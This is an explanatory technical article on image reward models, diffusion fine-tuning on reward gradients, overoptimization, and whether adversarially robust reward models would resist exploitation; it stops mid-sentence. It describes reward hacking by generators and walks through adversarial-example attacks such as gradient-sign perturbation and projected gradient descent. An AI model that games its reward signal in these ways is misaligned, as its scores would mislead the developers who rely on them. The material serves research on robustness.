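# Would adversarially robust reward models resist gradient-based exploitation?

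## Reward models, image generators and adversarial examples

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output, such as a picture or a written answer, a single score meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers train reward models on human comparisons and then use the scores to tune generators, the networks that make the pictures or write the answers. This improves the outputs at first, but with further tuning the scores often keep rising while the outputs get worse, because the generator has shifted towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Image classifiers have a weakness that looks similar. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered images, partly remedies this weakness, and the same method might help reward models.

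### Learning a score from comparisons

People compare two pictures more reliably than they rate one on a scale, so the training data for an image reward model consists of choices. Each record holds a prompt $c$, the picture $x_w$ that an annotator preferred and the picture $x_l$ that the annotator rejected. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives for images, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

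$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,c)$ is the score of picture $x$ for prompt $c$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

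Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred picture leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs the network gets wrong account for most of the adjustment.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device." The model stands in for what people would actually prefer, and the loss pushes its scores to match those preferences only on pictures like those in the comparison data. The network also scores pictures unlike any that the annotators saw, but nothing in its training has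 checked those scores.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes, collected between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. It consists of a pretrained model with 27 billion parameters and an added linear layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. Much of the research on images uses public reward models such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), generators can exploit scores of this kind through brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. The training of the 27-billion-parameter model seems to have been designed with this in mind, since it randomly varied those three properties and added random noise to the pixels.

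### From noise to a picture

The image generators in question are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a picture $x_0$ gets mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is almost the clean picture and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy picture and learns to predict the noise in it.

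Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, and at every step the network's prediction of the noise yields an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The estimate is an average over all the pictures that could lie behind $x_t$, which makes the early ones blurry. The sampler then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, give the update for DDIM, a common sampler:

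$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

After the last step the noise is gone and a picture remains. (In text-to-image models the network also receives the prompt at every step, which the formulas leave out.)

What matters for the rest is that each step consists of multiplications, additions and a pass through a neural network, all of which have derivatives. The finished picture is therefore a differentiable function of the starting noise, the prompt and the generator's weights, $x_0(x_T, c; \theta)$. A reward model at the end of the chain extends it by one more differentiable link, and the chain rule gives the effect of the generator's weights on the score:

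$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0, c)$$

The last factor is the input gradient, the derivative of the reward model's score with respect to each pixel value of the picture. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it is a list of 786,432 numbers, each giving the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value rose slightly. The other factor depends only on the generator. Reward-gradient fine-tuning updates the generator by this formula, so the reward model influences the generator only through the input gradient. The pictures should improve if the input gradient points towards changes that people would welcome. Often it does not, for a reason that researchers have studied in classifiers.

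### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image network misclassify a picture by making a change that people could hardly perceive. They found the change by maximizing the network's error. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misjudges it.

The lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, present the attack as ordinary training turned around. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it:

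$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is the change to the picture. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of that change, and the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Two norms are common. The $L_\infty$ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 0.01 lets every value change by up to 0.01. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. A limit is essential because without one an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would then be correct.

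The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They computed the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the input, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of that sign. The step is about the size of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look identical to a person. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the image.

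Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. In a model that multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can move each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, which is very large for a sum that a sigmoid will turn into a probability. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by less than 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

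A model's response to random noise is therefore a poor guide to what a directed search can do to it, and training with random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two versions trained with random noise on the pixels misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. These were small networks on an easy task, but the result gives little reason to expect that the pixel noise in the 5-million-vote reward model's training would protect it against a search along its gradient.

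An attack can start from random noise instead of a real photograph. Mądry and colleagues reproduce an experiment that took one gradient-sign step from noise towards the class "airplane". In many cases the network then classified the result as an airplane with at least 50% confidence, although any person would call it static.

### When the score and the preference part

Overoptimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while true preference stalls or falls. Many papers call it reward hacking. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does improve at the task it was trained on, but that task was the wrong one.

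Overoptimization is awkward to measure because finding true preferences means asking people repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a method that later work has widely adopted. They took pairs of answers from a text generator and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a generator against a smaller model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

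They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and policy-gradient training is reinforcement learning that uses only the scores of sampled outputs. For best-of-$n$ the gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the generator's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the last $d$ in the formula becomes $\log d$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, hence a later and higher peak, and the authors read this as a gain in robustness.

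Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers moving outside the data on which the small model trained, which bears directly on what a defence would have to do. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the small model's score would not explain the fall, because optimizing that score would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the gold score. Neither of Gao and colleagues' methods used the reward model's gradient, so overoptimization does not depend on it.

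The authors acknowledge that a gold model is not a person, and that two reward models may share mistakes, in which case the gold score would hide some of the damage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still used the same design three years later, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and small models of 70 and 160 million. Image researchers often settle for a second reward model that the generator was not trained against. Kim and Sim tuned a generator on HPSv2 and judged the results with PickScore and ImageReward, and they note that such a check works only if the models have different weaknesses. This condition may not hold, because Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a change made to fool one network often fools another trained on different data.

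### The analogy and the question

Kim and Sim state that a generator trained on a reward model's gradient does to that model what an attacker does to a classifier. Both processes hold the scoring network fixed, compute its input gradient, and change the image in the direction that raises the score. An attacker changes one image, while fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and so affects all its later images. This does not require anyone to intend harm. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that when a reward model supplies the training signal, exploiting it is part of the training objective, and that the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent. In security terms, reward-gradient fine-tuning is a white-box attack, one with full access to the target's weights. *Understanding Reward Hacking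 in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that this access makes gradient-based methods more prone to reward hacking than methods that use only scores.

The parallel between training a generator and attacking a classifier is imperfect. A classifier's attacker knows that the right label has not changed, so any change in the output is an error, whereas a generator that raises its reward may have made a better picture, which is the purpose of training. A generator's weights also have to serve many prompts and noise samples, so it cannot tailor a separate faint pattern to each picture as freely as an attacker can. But no perturbation radius limits the generator, so over thousands of updates it can move from a photograph-like picture to something that no annotator ever judged.

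Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on the worst altered version of each example within a perturbation radius. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) claims that better robustness would help against reward hacking. Kim and Sim considered a robust reward model impractical because it would need a more expressive network and more labelled data, so they looked for a substitute. No one appears to have tested the idea directly by adversarially training an image reward model and then fine-tuning a generator on its gradient, so the evidence has to come from robust classifiers, substitutes like Kim and Sim's, and text generators.

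An adversarially robust reward model might resist a generator that climbs its gradient if its input gradients point towards changes that people would recognize as improvements. But that may not be enough, because adversarial training covers small changes to familiar pictures, and a generator can make large ones.

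## How a reward model's gradient trains an image generator, and how the images degrade

The most computationally demanding step in reward-gradient fine-tuning is calculating the derivative of the image with respect to the generator's weights, because the generator runs the same network dozens of times to make each image. Every practical method leaves out part of this derivative, and the methods differ mainly in which part they leave out.

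### Carrying the gradient back through the sampling steps

Collecting the terms of the DDIM update gives each sampling step the form

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\, x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where the noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. Let $g_t$ stand for the derivative of the score with respect to the noisy picture $x_t$, so that $g_0$ is the input gradient. The chain rule gives one formula for carrying the gradient back a step and another for the resulting change in the weights:

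$$g_t = \left(a_t I + b_t \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the sum has one term for each sampling step. The term for $t=1$ uses the input gradient directly and belongs to the final step, which removes the remaining noise. In a 50-step sampler, the term for $t=50$ belongs to the first step, and its gradient has passed back through the network 49 times. Stable Diffusion, the open generator in most of these experiments, denoises a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels, so the gradient has to pass back through the decoder first.

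Computing the full sum takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values of every layer at every step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that this would take about 1 terabyte for Stable Diffusion, or 20 gigabytes for each of 50 steps. They halved this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction $BA$ added to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. This reduced the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000. They then cut the memory to 15 gigabytes with gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of the intermediate values and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Checkpointing roughly doubled the computation.

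The gradient can also explode. If each pass through the network lengthened it by 10%, 49 passes would lengthen it about a hundredfold, and the earliest sampling steps would contribute far more to the total than the later ones. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) found that gradients explode as they pass back through more steps.

### What each method leaves out

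Clark and colleagues' basic method, DRaFT, draws a prompt and some noise, generates a picture in 50 steps, scores it, carries the gradient back through all 50 steps and updates the LoRA corrections. A variant, DRaFT-$K$, treats the noisy picture $x_K$ as a constant, so only the last $K$ steps contribute to the gradient. This saved computation and also worked better. After 10,000 updates on the reward model HPSv2, the average score had risen from 0.270 to 0.303 with all 50 steps, 0.343 with ten, 0.350 with five and 0.347 with one. Limiting the gradient's norm helped the 50-step version, but it still scored lower than the shorter ones. Beyond 30 steps, the gradient was also almost at right angles to the one-step gradient.

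A gradient that passes through only the last step still changes the whole process, since every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights for only part of the sampling, the pictures changed little until the weights had been active for 10 to 20 steps. Their best method, DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"), also passes the gradient through only the last step. It makes copies of the finished picture, usually two, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises each in one step and sums the reward gradients. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with about 10% more computation, and reached 0.354.

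ReFL is slightly older and comes from *ImageReward* (2023), which also introduced the reward model of that name. The generator runs without recording gradients until a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40. It then jumps straight to its estimate of the clean picture, $\hat x_0$, the reward model scores the estimate, and the gradient passes back through that one jump. The step is chosen from the last ten because, before about step 30, the scores of such estimates did not reliably separate good pictures from bad ones. According to *ImageReward*, always using the final step made training very unstable. Clark and colleagues found the opposite with DRaFT-1, which always uses the final step and scored slightly higher than ReFL. They trained only LoRA corrections and limited the gradient's length, which may explain the difference.

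Prabhudesai and colleagues returned to long chains with AlignProp. When every update used all 50 steps, the generator collapsed within two epochs (passes through the training prompts) and produced the same image for every prompt. They therefore drew the number of steps for each update at random between 0 and 50. After 100 epochs, this method scored 3.30 on HPSv2, which they report on a scale ten times larger, compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one. This ranking contradicts Clark and colleagues', but the comparison did not account for long chains making each update slower.

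Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed the cause of the growth. Their method, DRTune, treats the noisy picture that enters the network as a constant, so the large bracket in the first formula shrinks to the number $a_t$. Without this change the gradient's length shot up beyond about 15 steps. With it, $g_t$ is simply the input gradient multiplied by a known number, and the method can train a few steps spread evenly over the chain and skip the others. Wu and colleagues gave each method two hours on four A100 processors and then measured the reward it had been trained on:

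| Method | Sampling steps trained per update | HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | Asymmetry (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one, among the last 20 | 39.43 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | the last one | 39.02 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | the last ten | 37.62 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | a random number, counted from the end | 34.04 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | five, evenly spaced | 40.63 | 0.055 |

The asymmetry column comes from separate runs that rewarded images for matching their own mirror image. Only the generator trained with DRTune learned to do this. Symmetry depends on layout, which the early sampling steps determine, and the other methods train those steps weakly or not at all.

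In DRaFT-1, ReFL and DRTune, the reward model's input gradient passes through only the decoder and a scaling factor before it reaches the generator's weights. A misleading pattern in that gradient therefore enters the weight update directly. These are also the best-performing methods.

### How the pictures go wrong

Moderate training improves the images. Human judges preferred ReFL's images to those of the untuned generator in 58.8% of comparisons. When asked about image quality, judges preferred the images from a generator tuned with AlignProp on HPSv2 in 79.2% of comparisons. Longer training degrades the images, in ways that depend on the reward.

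Loss of variety is the best documented failure. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on 45 prompts, each naming an animal, to raise its score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates a picture from 1 to 10 without seeing the prompt. The pictures improved and then converged on nearly the same high-scoring image. Randomly switching off parts of the reward model (dropout) did not prevent this, even at a rate of 95%. Rewarding dissimilar pictures within a batch restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

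*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that, if nothing restrains the generator, it gets the highest average score by always producing the single best-scoring picture for each prompt. This would be true even if the reward model matched people's preferences exactly, so the collapse need not be a sign of deficient rewards, as Clark and colleagues took it to be. The proof also explains why dropout failed, because a reward model with dropout is still a reward to maximize. So is an adversarially trained reward model, which means robustness alone should not be expected to preserve variety, though it could change which picture the generator converges on.

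The images' colour and style shift toward whatever the particular reward model scores highly. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic, and long runs on either HPSv2 or PickScore reduced both variety and realism. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, and it added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

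Other rewards produced noise and unwanted texture. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT both tended to generate over-detailed pictures covered in fine noise when the target was ImageReward. When Clark and colleagues trained for many steps on the score of CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, quality fell while the score kept improving. They also rewarded pictures for being hard to compress as JPEG files. That reward is a formula rather than a learned model, but pushing it too far still produced harsh texture and an octopus with more than eight arms.

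One of their experiments comes close to a classic adversarial attack. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was how confident ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was that the picture showed a cat. The generator learned to add cat-like textures to the animals while hardly changing their shapes. Its weights have to work for every picture, which seems to be why it learned a cruder change that people can see, instead of the invisible changes an attacker would make.

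Malformed objects have a different cause. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These appeared with each of three rewards: the human-preference model HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a language model trained to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. The researchers also tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such defects. HPS scored the picture without defects higher in 53% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 42% and ImageReward in 68%; guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training within a small perturbation radius does not address these mistakes, because the differences between the pictures are large and visible.

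### Does access to the gradient make it worse?

The main alternative, policy-gradient training, uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, so that each step has a probability, and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

DDPO, a method from 2023, uses the reward as a single number. So does GRPO, which compares each picture's score with those of other pictures for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on GRPO for images, video, sound and other outputs.

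Several researchers believe that gradient access aggravates reward hacking. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of reward-gradient methods, and Kim and Sim attribute reward hacking to input gradients that are not robust, so they replaced the reward with a flattened one. The belief contains two claims. The first, that gradients drive the score up faster, is well supported. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, and AlignProp reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Zhang and colleagues report an exception in which their policy-gradient run converged in 1,000 updates and DRaFT in 4,000, although DRaFT still took less time. If two methods train for equally long, the faster one starts to degrade the images sooner.

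The second claim is that a generator trained with the reward model's gradient makes worse pictures at the same score. This is the claim that matters for robust reward models, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang and colleagues come nearest to a fair numerical comparison. They trained on 1.5 million prompts with ImageReward as the target, and the score rose from 0.170 to 0.818 with DRaFT and to 0.845 with their policy-gradient method. On the aesthetic predictor, a held-out reward model (one not used in training), DRaFT fell from 5.783 to 5.645 while the policy-gradient method rose to 5.918. Human judges also ranked the policy-gradient pictures first, DRaFT's third and ReFL's fourth among five methods. But the policy-gradient run also kept training on ordinary captioned pictures, which holds a generator close to its original behaviour. That may explain the result more than the fact that the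 method didn't use the reward model's gradient.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite when they asked people to judge the images. The judges preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's on quality 82.4% of the time, even though AlignProp had reached a much higher score on the shared reward, HPSv2. In each study, the researchers' own method did better.

Third-party comparisons show failures both in methods that backpropagate the reward's gradient (AlignProp, ReFL and DRaFT) and in DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared images at equal aesthetic scores and found that those from both AlignProp and DDPO were saturated in style, background and sunlight. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) plotted variety and fit to the prompt against the aesthetic score. ReFL and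 DRaFT reached high scores, but variety and fit to the prompt both fell sharply. DDPO lost variety quickly and never reached a comparable score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) had to use sample images from the last checkpoint before collapse for both DRaFT and DDPO.

Images can degrade severely even when training doesn't use the reward model's gradient. Policy-gradient training, which doesn't use it, produced all the malformed rackets and limbs described above, and the run that used HPS alone began to collapse after about 1,200 updates. In *iADD* (2026), DDPO and a later policy-gradient method produced increasingly cartoonish, over-saturated pictures as the reward rose. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained generators with seven reinforcement-learning methods, also without the reward gradient, until each had an aesthetic score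 near 6.0. They then measured FID, the statistical distance of a set of pictures from a reference set. It ranged from 49 for their own method to 101 for the worst, with DDPO at 95, so the damage can differ twofold between methods trained on the same reward to about the same score.

Training on a reward's gradient does not have to reduce variety. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) uses the gradient without pushing the generator towards a single best image, and it kept more variety than ReFL and DRaFT at similar rewards. The training objective seems to matter at least as much as access to the gradient. If so, a robust reward model would remove only part of the problem, the damage caused by misleading input gradients. It would also have to score the tuned generator's images accurately.

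### How the generator limits exploitation

LoRA confines the update to a small family of changes, and the weight decay that Clark and colleagues used pulls those changes back towards zero, but neither does much to stop the generator from exploiting the reward model. The collapse on animal prompts happened with rank-8 LoRA, in a run of 2,000 updates on four images each. In AlignProp, LoRA reached a higher reward (3.30) than training the whole denoising network (3.09). DRaFT-LV shows that passing the gradient through fewer sampling steps does not keep the reward down either.

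Deliberate restraints work better. Early stopping keeps a version of the generator from before the damage set in. ReFL mixes in ordinary training on captioned pictures. A third option penalizes the generator for leaving its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For diffusion models Clark and colleagues computed this penalty as the squared difference between the noise predictions of the tuned and the original network:

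$$\beta\,\big\|\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{original}}\big\|^2$$

They also tried shrinking the LoRA correction after training by multiplying it by a number below 1. They compared the remedies by training on HPSv2 and checking the results with PickScore. Shrinking gave a better trade-off between the two scores than early stopping or the penalty. It also needs only one training run, while the penalty needs a new run for every value of $\beta$.

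Cross-checks between reward models give a rough idea of how much of a gain on one carries over to another. Training with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training on PickScore raised it by 0.018, about a fifth as much. Legitimate differences in what the two models reward may explain some of the gap, and some of the gain that carried over may come from errors they share.

The penalty has a precise effect in theory. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from a known result: a generator trained to the optimum under a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$ produces picture $x$ with probability

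$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{original}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two pictures were equally likely at first and deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates one of them by $5\beta$. The tuned generator will then produce that one about 148 times as often as the other. A picture that was originally a million times rarer needs a lead of about $14\beta$ just to draw level. The penalty therefore protects best against exploits that the original generator would almost never have produced. It offers little protection against exploits close to its usual output, and it holds back real improvements just as strongly as false ones.

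### Penalizing only the doubtful pictures

He and colleagues try to avoid that last cost. Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to pictures whose score looks untrustworthy. For each picture in a batch it computes the share of the other pictures that it beats on the training reward, and the same share on two inexpensive reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The uncertainty is the difference:

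$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)\big) + w\big(r_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the share of the batch that a picture beats on a given reward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO penalizes roughly the most uncertain 10% of pictures and leaves the rest unpenalized. It replaces the reference copy with the current generator whenever the generator has moved far enough from that copy, or after a set number of updates. It also gives more weight to pictures that score above their group's average and look unlike the others, using each picture's distance to its nearest neighbour as the multiplier.

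The experiments used GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rule-based rewards. One reads the text in a picture and checks its accuracy, and the other, GenEval, checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. PickScore and the newer preference model HPSv3 served as held-out rewards:

| Training | Score on the training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
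|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text accuracy, 600 updates** | | | | |
| Untuned generator | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| **GenEval, 2,000 updates** | | | | |
| Untuned generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
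| GRPO, penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On text accuracy, GARDO matched the unpenalized run's score and kept the held-out rewards at the untuned generator's level. On GenEval, it avoided most of the damage, but HPSv3 still ended below its starting value. The selective penalty was only partly responsible for the GenEval result, because without the extra weight for unusual pictures HPSv3 fell further, to 8.61, and variety fell to 19.98. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 highest in both tasks but scored lower on the training reward.

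He and colleagues also report gains on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because the method relied partly on both models to choose which pictures to penalize. The selection also fails wherever the auxiliary models share the training reward's weaknesses. The experiments used policy-gradient training on rule-based rewards, so they don't show how well a selective penalty would restrain a generator that follows the input gradient of a learned reward model.

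## How adversarial training changes a reward model

Adversarial training changes the reward model itself, unlike GARDO and the other restraints on the generator. In particular, it changes the model's input gradient, which ordinary training barely controls. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of the pictures in the comparison data, so two reward models can give all those pictures identical scores and still have very different input gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reproduces a proof of a similar result for classifiers, whose input gradients can change arbitrarily while their loss and accuracy stay the same.

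### Training on the worst nearby pair

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the usual attack within the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. If the worst loss around a picture is small, no change to it within the radius can fool the network.

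A reward model's loss comes from a pair of pictures, and both can change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(c,x_w,x_l)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_w\|,\|\delta_l\|\le\varepsilon} -\log\sigma\big(r(x_w+\delta_w,c)-r(x_l+\delta_l,c)\big)\Big]$$

This loss grows as the preferred picture's score lead over the rejected one shrinks. The worst-case perturbations therefore lower the preferred picture's score and raise the rejected picture's score, each as far as the radius allows. The search for each perturbation can run separately. The search on the rejected picture corresponds to reward-gradient fine-tuning, and the weight update then pushes the inflated score back down.

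The objective assumes that the annotator would still make the same choice after the change. That is reasonable when the change is imperceptible and the preference was clear, but less so for near-ties. Models that predict an absolute quality rating have a harder time. According to *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), plain adversarial training does not carry over to them directly, and researchers adjust the ratings of the attacked pictures so that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not suffer too much. (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the same name for a different procedure, which adds overrated text answers to the comparison data as rejected examples and sets no small radius.)

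The closest test of the pairwise objective used an image-similarity metric, LPIPS. People saw a picture and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) trained the metric on such choices while an attack altered one of the two versions. For distortions made by convolutional networks, this training lowered the metric's agreement with people on unattacked pictures only slightly, from 83.5 to 83.0 out of 100. When an attack changed both versions by up to 8/255 per pixel value, the ordinary metric scored 68.9 and the robust one 73.7. Across six kinds of distortion, the gain under this attack ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 points. These gains are modest, possibly because the training adjusted only how the metric weighted an existing network's features, not the features themselves.

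Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied a similar objective to CLIP to get better input gradients. The attack lowered the match between a picture and its caption, and the training restored it. They kept CLIP's text encoder fixed. They also chose a small $L_2$ radius of 1.5, equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 1/255, because they expected a larger radius to damage what CLIP had already learned.

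### One round of projected gradient descent

Finding the exact worst change to a picture is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For a preference pair and an $L_\infty$ radius, one round goes as follows:

1. Add a random change within the radius to each picture.
2. Compute the reward model's input gradient at both altered pictures.
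3. Move every pixel value of the preferred picture by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers its score, and every pixel value of the rejected picture by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises its score.
4. Pull any change that has left the radius back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the reward model's weights once on the altered pair.

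In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

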